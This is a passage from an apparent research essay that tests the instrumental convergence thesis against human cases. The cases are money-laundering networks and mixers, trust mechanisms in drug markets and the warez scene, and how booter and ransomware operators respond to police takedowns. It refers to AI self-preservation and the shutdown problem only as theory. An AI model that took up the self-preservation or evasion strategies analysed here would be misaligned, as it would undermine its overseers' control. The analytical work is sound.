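The service worked because its customers had different things to exchange. Gangs in Britain had cash and wanted cryptocurrency, which they could spend on more drugs or guns without moving banknotes across a border. Ransomware groups had cryptocurrency but needed to hide where it came from. Wealthy Russians wanted to invest in Western countries despite sanctions.

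| Customer | Apparent purpose | What the agency reports |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected criminal groups in Britain | Profit, partly reinvested in crime | One courier network collected cash for at least 22 groups in four months |
| Ryuk, a ransomware group | Profit | Over $2.3 million in suspected ransoms in 2021 |
| A Russian client | Property in Britain | Over £2 million in March 2022 |
| The alleged source of funds from RT, a Russian broadcaster | Probably support for a Russian-language media organisation in Britain | No sum |
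| People linked to Russian intelligence | Payments to spies in Britain and Europe | No sum |

The last customer matters most for the thesis, but the National Crime Agency has changed its account. In 2024 the agency wrote that Russia had funded espionage through Smart from late 2022 to summer 2023. Its November update the following year, *Operation Destabilise* (2025), says only that people associated with the Russian intelligence services "attempted to use" Smart in summer 2023. The intended recipients included a group of Bulgarians led by Orlin Roussev, whom a court has since convicted of spying for Russia. The agency's *SOC Finance* (2026), part of its yearly assessment of serious and organised crime, also describes an attempt.

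The later wording is safer to rely on. An attempt is still useful evidence of Goal Pursuit but weaker evidence of Goal Realization, because the money may never have reached the spies.

The networks often charged a commission of as little as 3%. The National Crime Agency calculated that, at that rate, they would have to launder about £700 million to earn back the £20 million seized by the end of 2024. This assumes that the networks, not their customers, bore the loss. By summer 2024, launderers in London were charging much more because it had become difficult to work there.

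By 2026 the operation had led to 129 arrests and the seizure of more than £25 million in Britain, according to the National Crime Agency. The agency estimates that the networks laundered tens of billions of dollars worldwide. But the Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026) gives a figure of 119 arrests. In September the Home Office announced 500 new officers, partly to build on the operation.

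It is also unclear whether the networks succeeded in their most ambitious venture, buying a bank. In its 2025 update, the National Crime Agency reported that a company linked to TGR's leader had bought 75% of Keremet, a bank in Kyrgyzstan. Keremet then handled payments for a Russian state bank that supported military suppliers. But the agency's August alert, *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026), says only that people connected with the networks tried to acquire a stake. If the purchase did go through, the networks gained a bank that could serve many kinds of client, including a state at war.

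### ChipMixer

ChipMixer was a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools customers' coins to make it hard to trace whose money went where. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Investigation Leads to Takedown of Darknet Cryptocurrency Mixer*, ChipMixer processed more than $3 billion in unlawful transactions between August 2017 and March 2023. German police then seized its servers and more than $46 million in cryptocurrency.

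American prosecutors charged Minh Quốc Nguyễn, a Vietnamese man, with running ChipMixer. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned and wanted people, lists him as wanted by the FBI. The claims about ChipMixer's customers are allegations from the criminal complaint.

The largest category of money that passed through ChipMixer was stolen funds, at more than $700 million, including the proceeds of North Korean thefts. More than $200 million was linked to darknet markets, and more than $35 million to shops selling stolen cards, passwords and data. Criminals connected to about 37 types of ransomware sent $17 million. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used bitcoin that had passed through the service to buy infrastructure for malware called Drovorub. The complaint's published summary does not include the amount of that purchase.

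These amounts add up to about $952 million, slightly less than a third of the total. The summary does not identify who sent the rest. The categories also describe the money's source more often than its intended use, so the figures cannot show what share of the business served states.

The GRU seems to have used the service to hide who was paying for its servers, whereas the ransomware gangs wanted to hide where their money came from. The GRU may therefore not have been laundering money in the legal sense. Parker's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* lists a charge of handling transactions designed to conceal the proceeds of crime. The Justice Department does not say that the GRU's bitcoin came from crime, and it could have come from an ordinary government budget.

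Mixing also gives very different customers a reason to use the same service, because a mixer hides each customer's money among the others'. A spy service could build a private mixer, but it would be of little use without other people's money. Some of the sharing therefore comes from how mixers work, and is weak evidence of how often spies and criminals independently choose the same supplier.

Other mixers allegedly had the same range of customers as ChipMixer. The US Department of Justice has also charged the operators of Blender.io and Sinbad.io, which it says helped both ransomware criminals and state-sponsored hackers. Customers could also use more than one service. In another case, the department alleges that a ransomware operator used ChipMixer and also exchanged cryptocurrency for cash.

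### Huione Group

Huione Group is a Cambodian business whose companies included a payment service, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace. Its customers could convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money and back. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, concluded in May 2025 that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. In October 2025 FinCEN issued a final rule to cut the group off from the American financial system.

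FinCEN attributed at least $37 million of the money to North Korean thefts, $36 million to cryptocurrency investment scams and $300 million to other online scams. Together these make up about 9% of the total, an even smaller share than the named customers accounted for at ChipMixer.

The scammers presumably wanted to get rich, whereas North Korea wanted to fund its weapons programmes. North Korea also pays for these programmes with the wages of IT workers placed in foreign companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*.

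American authorities say that North Korean hackers' money passed through both ChipMixer and Huione. The two services worked differently and had no reported connection, which suggests that the hackers cared more about getting the money laundered than about who did it. However, professional intermediaries may have chosen the services for them.

### Is money a goal or a means?

If one drug dealer wants money for a bigger house and another wants it to support elderly parents, their shared pursuit of money is an example of instrumental convergence. The example is not very informative, because almost any two people with jobs pursue money for different purposes. Investigators also rarely know what criminals ultimately want.

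When people's aims are known, they can turn out to be similar. The National Crime Agency reports that Valeriy Popovych, a launderer who collected cash from a courier working for Smart, used his profits to buy a second house in south-west London worth almost £1 million. According to VOA, the US Treasury says that TGR helped rich Russians buy British property. Popovych and the Russians may have had much the same goal, even though he was a criminal in Britain and they were trying to get around financial restrictions.

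One test of whether money is a group's final goal is what the group would do if someone gave it all the money it wanted. A drug gang would have little reason to keep selling drugs, so money is its final goal. A spy service would still want information and North Korea would still want weapons, so money is only a means for them.

The test is imperfect because a gang leader might carry on for the status, and North Korean officials might keep some of the proceeds. Stolen money spent on one thing can also free up other funds for something else, so nobody can say exactly what the money from a particular theft paid for. But we can still know that a government with a weapons programme wants something besides wealth without tracing all of the money.

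Laundering is easier to classify as an instrumental goal than money is. Launderers charge a fee, so customers end up with less money than before, and nobody would pay the fee unless laundering helped with something else. This is true even of a gang that wants only wealth. The remaining question is whether groups with different final goals use laundering.

| Customers compared | Do their final goals differ? | What both need | Value as evidence |
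|---|---|---|---|
| Two drug gangs | Probably not | To disguise profits | Weak |
| A drug gang and a rich Russian evading sanctions | Perhaps | To spend money that banks would question | Limited |
| A ransomware gang and North Korea | Yes | To disguise stolen or extorted cryptocurrency | Stronger |
| A ransomware gang and the GRU | Yes | To separate a payment from the person behind it | Strongest, but based on one alleged purchase |

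Two gangs using the same laundering service is weak evidence that actors with different goals converge on the same means, because the gangs want the same thing and face similar obstacles. A courier network that served 22 groups is little stronger as evidence, since a shared final aim is enough to explain what they did, as it was for the hypothetical intruders who all wanted the directors' email.

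A gang and North Korea are better evidence because both need to launder money but want to use it for different things. Both are still trying to increase their income, though, so the comparison mainly shows that acquiring resources can serve more than one final goal.

A gang and a spy service differ more in their goals. The people trying to pay Roussev's group were spending money, not trying to make it, and so was the GRU when it bought infrastructure. The evidence of their purpose is also fairly independent of the laundering. The first case led to convictions for spying, and in the second a military intelligence unit bought equipment for malware. This is stronger evidence for the thesis because wanting to be rich cannot explain why the spies used the same services as the gangs.

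However, these customers share a need for concealment, not a desire for more money. A spy service with a state budget may already have all the money it needs. Describing every customer as "seeking money" would miss this difference and overstate the evidence for resource acquisition.

### How much the surroundings explain

The customers did not invent laundering separately. Smart and TGR had strong links to the Russian financial sector, so people connected with Russian intelligence could have heard of them through ordinary contacts. Both espionage examples, the GRU's use of ChipMixer and the attempt to use Smart, also involve Russia. They may reflect a habit that Russian services share, which would make them closer to one case than two.

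There is better evidence that the customers were responding to their environment. The National Crime Agency gives three reasons why gangs hire launderers: the work is complicated, specialists have access to services that gangs lack, and hiring someone else puts distance between a gang and its money. None of these reasons depends on what the gang plans to buy, so they could apply equally to a spy service, although the agency does not make that comparison.

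Sanctions come close to testing whether a change in circumstances alone can lead people to launder money. The National Crime Agency judges that the war in Ukraine, the sanctions that followed and the wider use of cryptocurrency almost certainly increased demand for Russian-speaking launderers. Many of the Russians affected presumably wanted the same houses and investments as before, but ordinary banks would no longer help them. If so, they took up laundering because their circumstances changed, even though their final goals stayed the same.

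The agency's judgement covers overall demand rather than particular clients. Some Russians may have hidden money long before the sanctions, and others may have given up on investing in Britain. The agency also thinks it highly likely that action against some cryptocurrency exchanges moved business to other platforms in Russia and friendly countries. This again suggests that customers wanted the service more than a particular supplier, but it does not show which customers moved.

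### The groups that investigators do not see

A launderer's records cover only its customers, so they leave out groups that never needed to launder money. A hacktivist group that floods websites for a cause may have no income to disguise, and neither BrickerBot's author nor the person who defaced the Japanese website had any obvious profits. Some spy units may be able to pay their agents through official channels. If most groups that don't seek profit manage without launderers, the few spies among the customers would make laundering seem more common among such groups than it is.

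Investigators also have good reason to look for services with many customers, since stopping one launderer can disrupt dozens of gangs. The National Crime Agency says in its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) that it will target the laundering networks that pose "the greatest illicit finance risk to the UK". A network that serves drug gangs, ransomware groups and a hostile state is more likely to fit that description than one that serves three local gangs. The agency also describes the report's contents as highlights suitable for publication, so less striking cases may never become public.

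The way police investigate can have the same effect. If they follow a gang's money to a launderer, they may also find the launderer's other customers, but they won't find any this way if the gang launders its own money. The National Crime Agency says that "many" organised crime groups hire launderers but gives no percentage, so we don't know how common it is for gangs to launder their own.

We also don't know how much of the market these cases cover. According to the Home Office, the agency estimates that criminals launder more than £100 billion through Britain or British companies each year. The £25 million seized from Smart and TGR in Britain is tiny by comparison, though investigators seize only a small part of what they uncover.

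RUSI's *Operation Destabilise*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the case shows clear links between organised crime, sanctions evasion and hostile state activity. Those links could exist even if the customers never worked together or knew about each other. This is compatible with the thesis, which concerns each actor's own reasons for using the service. But the thesis also claims that a wide range of actors will have such reasons, and a list of customers does not show how wide that range is. To find out, researchers would have to start with groups whose goals they already knew, including activists and vigilantes, and check how each one handled its money.

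## Reputation and rules in markets and in groups that do not sell

A gang that hands its cash to a launderer cannot sue if the money disappears. Anyone who deals with strangers in the underground economy takes a similar risk, whatever their goals. If drug sellers and pirates who give software away reduce that risk in the same ways, the profit motive alone cannot explain their methods.

### Why cooperation is difficult

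Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, asks how cybercrime grew into an industry when its members have so little reason to trust each other. They cannot take a dispute to court, and they often know a partner only by a nickname, so they cannot easily threaten violence either. The partner may also be a police officer. Soska and Christin (2015) report in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* that undercover agents were among the former staff and sellers of the drug market Silk Road who set up a successor in 2013.

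Lusthaus takes the problem of cooperation from the economist Douglass North. People usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly and they know how the others have behaved. Cooperation is harder to sustain among large numbers of strangers, or when someone expects a deal to be their last. North's solution was institutions, which include formal rules and informal customs.

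Lusthaus's study draws on court documents, forum archives and the interviews described earlier. It covers only profit-driven crime, so it cannot show whether people with other aims build the same institutions.

### How cheating can ruin a market

Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* analyses the open chat channels where strangers traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools in the 2000s. It compares them to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones.

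Suppose that owners value their goods at anything from $0 to $1, with every value equally likely, and that buyers would pay one and a half times the owner's value. If everyone could see the quality, every item would sell. But if only the owners can see it and the price is 80 cents, they offer only the items they value at 80 cents or less. They value these at 40 cents on average, so buyers will pay at most 60 cents. At that price, owners withdraw the items they value above 60 cents, and buyers will pay at most 45. At any price p, buyers will pay at most 3p/4, so nothing sells.

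Stolen data is especially hard to judge because a buyer cannot tell whether the seller has sold the same card number to other people. A hacking tool may secretly send what it steals to its author. Some sellers, known as "rippers", take payment and deliver nothing.

Herley and Florêncio compare rippers to a tax on every deal. In their example, a card number costs $3.50, a working one yields $35, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If r is the share of card numbers that come from rippers, then

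35(1 − r) − 3.50 = 3.50

which makes r 80%. This is an illustration, not a measurement, because none of the studies they reviewed had documented a completed sale. There is more direct evidence of low quality, though. On one channel, 22% of the posted card numbers failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass.

### Making a name worth keeping

A lasting pseudonym is the simplest protection for buyers against cheating. Suppose a seller earns $20 from an honest sale and $100 from taking the money and sending nothing. Cheating brings in an extra $80, so staying honest is more profitable only if the seller's good name will bring more than four further sales. If the seller can freely start again under a new name, the old name gives buyers no protection. Herley and Florêncio describe this problem on the chat channels, where an accused ripper could change nickname.

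Ratings let everyone learn from one buyer's experience. Lusthaus describes marketplaces with numerical scores and written reviews, which save members from investigating each partner themselves. But *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* points out that dishonest sellers can create fake accounts to praise themselves. Vouching is harder to fake, because a buyer can ask someone they already know to recommend a seller.

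Neither method stops a seller from cheating if they are about to retire and no longer need a good name. Escrow can, because a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. But the buyer then has to trust the third party, who may steal the money in an exit scam. Some markets offered payments that needed the approval of any two of the buyer, the seller and the operator. The market Evolution claimed to have this feature, but it did not work as intended and customers rarely used it.

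If a dispute arises, a senior member may hear both sides and make a ruling. The loser may have to leave the market.

Entry tests are meant to keep out cheats and police. They were already in use by 1989, when *The Social Organization of the Computer Underworld*, a thesis, reproduced a questionnaire for new users of a hackers' bulletin board. New sellers in chat channels were often asked for samples of their goods. But strict tests also keep out customers, which is a serious drawback for sellers.

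### Trade on sixteen drug markets

Soska and Christin studied markets that used many of these methods. From 2013 to 2015 they copied the pages of 35 anonymous markets a total of 1,908 times, and analysed 16 of them in detail. They could not see payments, so they counted buyers' reviews and matched each one to the item's advertised price. Several large markets required a review after each order.

The sites were often offline, so a single visit missed many reviews. The researchers estimated the total by checking how much two visits overlapped. If the first visit finds M reviews, a later visit finds n reviews from the same period, and m reviews appear in both, then the estimated total is

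nM/m

For example, if the first visit finds 600 reviews, the second finds 500, and 300 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000. One visit to the market Agora typically found fewer than half of its reviews, but ten or more visits to a market could find about 90%.

Soska and Christin estimated that Silk Road was taking in about $300,000 a day in early 2013. They meant their figures as a lower bound, since they counted each review as a single item even if the customer had bought several. Fake reviews would push the figures up. But their estimate for Silk Road was consistent with the US government's calculation, based on payment records, that the market took in $214 million over its lifetime.

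Strangers can therefore trade on a large scale without courts, but these figures do not show which remedy made this possible. In a 2017 study of one drug market, Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten found that reputation gives even anonymous traders with doubtful intentions a reason to cooperate, according to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute.

The same methods seem to have worked less well for hacking tools and services. *First large-scale market analysis of underground cybercrime economy* (2018), a summary of research by Rolf van Wegberg and colleagues, estimates that criminals sold each other about $8 million worth of these on eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2017. At its early 2013 rate, Silk Road took in that much in 27 days.

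One possible reason is that a drug buyer can try what arrives, while the buyer of a stolen password cannot tell who else has it. But criminals also trade tools on forums and in private, so the gap may partly reflect where they prefer to trade. *Trust among Cybercriminals* argues that later forums for stolen card data developed ways to support trust and fraud on a huge scale.

### Pirates who compete for status

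The "warez scene", which dates from the early 1980s, is a network of groups that remove the copy protection from software and release it for free. Chandra's *Order in the Warez Scene* examines 18,398 information files that 432 groups attached to pirated PC games, and 2,152 notices addressed to the whole scene. Chandra classified the material alone, so no second researcher checked the classifications.

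A group gains reputation by releasing a working copy first, ideally on the day the game goes on sale. If the copy is faulty, a rival can release a "proper" version but has to explain what was wrong with the first. Independent boards award points and rank the groups. *Welcome to the scene* (Chandra, Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois, 2012) found that most groups were short-lived, and that the most respected ones had produced good releases consistently over long periods.

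In July 1996 five leading groups formed the Standards of Piracy Association and published one of the first sets of rules for PC games. They also banned a group called ROR for releasing "nothing but fakes and betas". When ROR changed its name to REFLUX, one of the five groups announced the new name in its own files. This made a bad reputation harder to escape than it was on the chat channels.

The rules changed as games grew larger and the groups disagreed. In 1998 a dispute over the size of releases led three prominent groups to negotiate for more than two months and set up a new council. Later councils voted on the rules and included smaller groups.

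Most punishments were milder than a ban. In 2007 a group called TNT accused another, Unleashed, of stealing releases and recruiting in public, and published 178 files as evidence. Around that time other groups left Unleashed out of the greetings they usually exchanged, although it was still very active.

It is less clear whether these pirates want material rewards. The groups condemn profit in their files, and Eve (2020) argues that members care a great deal about prestige and very little about the software it gives them access to. But the US Department of Justice says that access to free software, games, films and music is almost always a primary motive, and that financial profit may motivate some members. Pirates have a reason to deny making money, and prosecutors have a reason to emphasise material gain. *Explaining the rise and fall of the Warez MP3 scene*, an insider account, attributes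 the growth of the scene's music branch to shared passion.

The warez scene is a useful comparison with drug markets because, even if the prosecutors are right about access, someone who wants free games has a different aim from someone who sells drugs. Some of the scene's members probably had mixed motives, though.

### What remains without the profit aim

| | Illicit markets | Warez scene |
|---|---|---|
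| Names | Sellers keep a nickname to keep their customers | Groups put their name on every release |
| Track record | Buyers' ratings and reviews | Ranking boards and criticism from rivals |
| Entry | Often easy, because sellers need customers | Through private channels and contacts |
| Protecting payments | Escrow | Not needed |
| Rules | Mostly made by the operators | Negotiated between groups |
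| Sanctions | Bad reviews and bans | Insults, removal of duplicate releases and bans |

The drug markets and the warez scene both have lasting names, public records of performance, and rules enforced by exclusion. The scene has no escrow because nobody there is supposed to pay. It can also be more secretive because it doesn't need customers. Soska and Christin could open accounts on the drug markets for free, whereas most pirate groups no longer gave outsiders any way to contact them.

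Drug sellers want a good reputation as a means to other goals, but pirates may want one for its own sake, so reputation is not a clear example of instrumental convergence.

The rules against cheating are a better example. Chandra treats the pirates' competition as a shared resource, like a fishery. A group that releases fakes may gain status for a while, but if many groups do so, status in the scene becomes worth less to everyone. Herley and Florêncio make a similar argument about rippers, who each take as much as they can and leave less for everyone in the market. Sellers and pirates therefore both have reason to want cheats punished, though sellers want to protect their income and pirates their contest for status.

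The pirates also seem to adapt their secrecy to their surroundings. Early groups published contact details, but after police raids almost all of them stopped, and people in the scene began to expect one another to use encryption. This is consistent with groups hiding when exposure becomes more dangerous. Selection could also have contributed, if the police caught the groups that stayed open.

### Did they borrow the idea from eBay?

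Some of the similarity between markets clearly comes from copying. Soska and Christin compare trading on Silk Road to trading on eBay and Amazon, and describe the escrow systems as very similar in spirit to those of legal sites. Later drug markets often based their pages loosely on Silk Road's. Ratings and escrow on sixteen markets are therefore much weaker evidence of convergence than sixteen independent inventions would be.

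People who use both legal and illegal sites could carry ideas between them. *Entanglement* (Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues, 2022) compared usernames on a legal internet marketing forum with those on cybercrime forums. At least 7.2% of the marketing forum's users also appeared on the crime forums, though most posted little there. The study did not trace any rule or rating system from one site to another.

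eBay cannot have been the source of everything, because it opened in 1995. Hackers were questioning newcomers by 1989, and pirates began attaching information files to their releases in 1990. But these older practices could themselves be a common source. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, trace underground forums back to the bulletin boards that software pirates used in the 1980s. This is Galton's problem again, because today's markets may have inherited some of their customs from pirates.

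More independent examples come from outside the underground. Chandra describes ranchers in Shasta County, United States, who kept order through gossip and social pressure instead of property law. Lusthaus's 2025 study adds diamond traders, who also govern themselves. Both groups came to value reputation without the internet. But ranchers and diamond traders are also earning a living, so the warez scene remains the main example here of people with a different aim.

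### The dull work of keeping a service running

Somebody has to apply the rules and keep the servers working. Collier and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who ran services selling denial-of-service attacks, and searched an archive of forums and chat channels. They found that much of the work resembled an ordinary office job. Forum moderators read large numbers of posts, handled complaints and removed spam. Some moderators were unpaid, and others often received about $20 a month.

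Operators also limited what customers could do. An administrator of one drug market banned three sellers in an evening for offering fentanyl, a powerful opioid. One attack service prohibited attacks on schools. Collier and colleagues attribute such rules partly to fear of the police and partly to sincere beliefs about what is acceptable.

An operator who spends hours on such dull work probably wants the service to keep running for some other reason, but a hired moderator may only want the $20.

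The work also limits how far people pursue a useful means. One operator lost all motivation after almost a year and left. The service could still have made money, but the operator no longer thought it was worth the effort. In Thorstad's terms, Goal Realization held without Goal Pursuit.

Routine work brought little prestige among pirates either. The couriers who only moved releases between servers ranked well below the groups that cracked the software, and automated scripts have gradually replaced these couriers.

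### Groups with an employer

Another way to avoid cheats is to stop dealing with strangers. Herley and Florêncio applied the economist Ronald Coase's theory that people form firms when buying what they need on the market is too costly or uncertain. They expected successful criminals to work in stable gangs and leave the open channels to newcomers, the unskilled, and rippers.

Researchers attributed about half of all phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing their passwords, to one gang, Rockphish. The operators of a botnet called Storm seem to have sent their own spam instead of renting the botnet to others. One campaign of 350 million emails earned them only $2,731.88, so being organised did not necessarily make them successful.

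A state espionage unit presumably has even less need for public ratings among its staff, because it knows who they are, pays their salaries, and can dismiss or prosecute them. But spies differ from drug sellers in both their goals and their surroundings, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference matters.

Gangs and pirates help to separate the effect of a group's final goal from the effect of having to judge strangers. A stable gang wants money, as a market seller does, but its members can rely on personal knowledge of each other. Pirates keep public records of performance even though most are not trying to sell anything. The need to judge strangers therefore seems to predict these institutions better than the final goal does, although this inference rests on only a few kinds of group. The inference also suggests that a state unit would lose its advantage when it buys from outsiders.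 If it bought an exploit on a forum, for example, it would have to judge an anonymous seller as any other customer does.

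## When groups survive a police takedown and when they close themselves

Self-preservation and goal preservation are the first two items on Bostrom's list. Police takedowns help test the first, because each one makes survival harder and researchers can watch what the operators do next. There is less evidence on goal preservation, and it comes from political hacking groups that took up paid work.

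### Takedowns of denial-of-service sites

The most detailed research concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Many customers use them to knock opponents out of online games. Booters are unusually easy to study because about three quarters of them publish a running count of their attacks. Researchers can also record many attacks as they happen by running decoys that imitate the servers booters use to amplify their traffic.

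Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, treated police actions as natural experiments, meaning events outside the researchers' control that change conditions at a known moment. They had no control group, because booters sell to customers all over the world. Instead they fitted a model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = a + b × week + season + d × takedown

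The last term is 1 in the weeks that a police action seems to have affected and 0 in all others, so d measures the size of the effect. For the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, d was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were about 32% below the level expected from the trend and the season.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | What the services did |
|---|---|---|---|
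| October 2016: HackForums closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | A replacement forum opened months later |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser | 21% | 3 weeks | New booters appeared after about two weeks |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 domains | 32% | 10 weeks | One seized booter returned in March under a similar name |
| December 2022: FBI seizes 49 domains | 20–40% | Six weeks at most | 25 of 48 booters returned |
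| May 2023: police seize 13 domains | No clear effect | None | All 11 booters returned |

The first three rows may credit the police with falls that had other causes, because Collier and colleagues looked for weeks in which attacks fell well below the model's prediction and then matched them to events. Differences between countries make the link between police action and the falls more believable. The Webstresser arrests had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, where operators have less reason to fear extradition. The December 2018 seizures had no significant effect in France, which has its own French-language booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) used traffic records from internet providers to study the same seizures and also found only a temporary fall.

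The longest effect came after HackForums, the main place where booter operators advertised, closed the section they used. Its owner did this after a phone call from an FBI agent, and nobody seized a booter. Losing a shared marketplace may have hurt every operator at once, whereas a seizure hurts some and leaves customers for the rest. But arrests and the release of Mirai's code came within weeks of the closure and may have caused some of the fall.

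The last two rows come from Vu, Kristoff and colleagues' *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Several of them had worked on the earlier study, and they helped the police by ranking the largest booters before the seizures. They also hosted the warning page shown on the seized sites, which let them log 20.7 million requests. Every Monday for two years, they collected attack counts from booters' websites, covering 207 sites in total, and they followed 52 of the booters' chat channels.

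The size of the December 2022 takedown's effect is uncertain because attacks also fell significantly in two of the four sets of records over the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

### Which operators came back

A market can recover even if none of its original members do. Vu and colleagues could tell market recovery from member recovery because they followed individual booters.

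Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Operators bought new domains, erased their old logs and added days to customers' subscriptions to make up for the interruption. Nineteen of the 25 kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending of the address. This fits the earlier point about reputation, since a familiar name helps customers find the site again.

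The name brought back few customers. Visits to the new sites were 80–90% lower than visits to the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered within six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over some of the customers, or that customers turned to other methods.

The other 23 booters did not return. Two operators said they were giving up, and offered their domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance work. A chat message from the day after the seizures described the income as risky and unsustainable, and another from five months later advertised skills in several programming languages. Most of the others left without explanation. Vu and colleagues looked for returning sites in the booters' own chat channels, so an operator who quietly started again under an unrelated name would have looked like one who had quit.

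In Thorstad's terms, Goal Realization probably held for nearly all of these operators, because a working site would have helped them make money. But only about half visibly pursued one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent may not pursue survival even when it would serve one of the agent's goals, because it may not serve all those goals taken together. An operator who wants money and also wants to stay out of prison may do better by closing.

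All 11 booters in the second wave came back, a higher rate of return than in the first. Nine of them had already returned after the first wave, and the less committed operators had gone by then. This selection would raise the rate of return even if no operator had become more determined.

Operators also showed some signs of learning. In the first wave, returning operators typically needed eight hours to get a site running after buying a new domain. The nine booters that went through both waves needed about one hour. The share of seized domains registered in the United States, where the FBI can most easily act, fell from 88% to 69%. These samples are too small for a reliable test, but both changes are consistent with operators adapting to the police.

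Customers took fewer precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy that the researchers could detect. Like operators, customers could have concealed themselves, but they had less reason to because police mostly pursue operators and many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

A booter can last for years under this pressure. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American authorities seized NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind, almost four years after seizing another of its domains. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that policing may nonetheless have reduced the number of attacks overall, although larger botnets and hijacked cloud servers have made attacks more intense.

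Nearly all booter operators want money, so their similar responses to takedowns are weak evidence that actors with different goals converge on the same means. Groups with other aims have also recovered. The botnet associated with the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon partly survived an FBI operation, as did several commercial proxy networks. Comparing state and commercial groups is more useful, but the comparison includes very few groups that were not selling something.

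### Giving up the name and keeping the people

Unlike the booter operators, who tried to keep their names, some criminals respond to pressure by abandoning theirs. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) notes that sites often re-form under different names and lists this among the limits of traditional policing.

A well-known example is DarkSide, a ransomware group whose attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 interrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States. Within days the group announced that it was closing. A similar group called BlackMatter appeared that summer and closed in the autumn. BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, followed almost immediately. The FBI wrote in April 2022 that many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers had links to the two earlier groups.

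Whether this counts as self-preservation depends on whether one treats the organisation or its members as the agent. DarkSide ended as an organisation, but some of its people, skills and contacts apparently carried on. Bostrom similarly noted that an agent able to copy itself has less reason to protect any single copy. If a team can reopen under a new name, closing may be the safest way to keep working.

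Booters also depend on their names more than ransomware groups do. A booter needs thousands of casual customers to find it. A ransomware group loses less by changing its name, because its victims do not choose it and it can recruit partners through private contacts. After the pipeline attack, the name DarkSide probably helped investigators more than it helped the group.

### When closing pays better than staying

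Operators sometimes close a healthy business because they can steal more than they would earn by staying open. In an exit scam, they shut down the service and keep the money customers entrusted to them. Drug markets are especially prone to this because they often hold payments in escrow, which gives a busy market control of a large sum of other people's money.

Suppose a site earns its operators $200,000 a month and has a 90% chance of surviving each month. They will receive next month's income with a probability of 0.9, the following month's with a probability of 0.81, and so on. Their expected future income is

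200,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 200,000 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $1.8 million

| Chance of surviving each month | Expected future income |
|---|---|
| 95% | $3.8 million |
| 90% | $1.8 million |
| 80% | $0.8 million |
| 50% | $0.2 million |

Operators who care only about money gain by leaving once they hold more than this amount. If a site holds $1 million of its customers' money, its operators do better to keep it open when its chance of survival is 90%, but to steal the money when that chance is 80%. Police pressure can therefore encourage exit scams, even on sites that the police never act against.

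Operators could also wait and steal the money later. If they hold a sum H, leaving now brings them H, while staying one more month and then leaving brings an expected 0.9 × ($200,000 + H). The two are equal when H is $1.8 million, so the threshold is unchanged if H stays constant. If deposits are growing, it can pay to wait beyond that point. For example, if operators hold $2 million now and will hold $2.5 million next month, waiting brings an expected 0.9 × $2.7 million, or $2.43 million. Customers may therefore be in most danger of theft when a large market stops growing.

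The calculation leaves out revenge, the risk of arrest after leaving, and any wish to treat customers fairly. It also assumes that the operators never work again. If they could open another site worth $500,000 to them, the threshold would fall from $1.8 million to $1.3 million. Lower earnings also reduce the threshold. In an online experiment, *How to Disrupt a Market* found that interfering with some deliveries reduced sellers' earnings. On a real market, this would also reduce the operators' commission.

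Evolution, one of the drug markets that Soska and Christin studied, closed in this way in March 2015. Its operators disappeared with bitcoin commonly estimated at about $12 million. The police had shut down several of its competitors in November 2014, and many of their customers had moved to Evolution. The operators therefore had more money to steal and a new reason to doubt that they would last.

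BlackCat ended in a similar way in 2024. The FBI had disrupted the group in December 2023, but it was soon attacking again. In February a partner used its ransomware against Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, and the company's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million. The partner then complained on a forum that BlackCat's operators had kept all of it. BlackCat's website displayed a police seizure notice, but Britain's National Crime Agency, whose logo was on the notice, said it had not been involved. The operators had apparently faked a takedown to cover their exit.

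A rough calculation suggests why BlackCat's operators might have left. American agencies estimated that the group had collected nearly $300 million in ransoms by September 2023, after about 22 months. If we assume that the operators usually kept a fifth, they earned about $2.7 million a month. Cheating this partner brought them an extra $17.6 million. By the formula above, leaving paid better if they put their chance of surviving each month below about 87%. After the FBI's operation, they could easily have thought it was lower, though nobody outside the group knows how they judged their chances.

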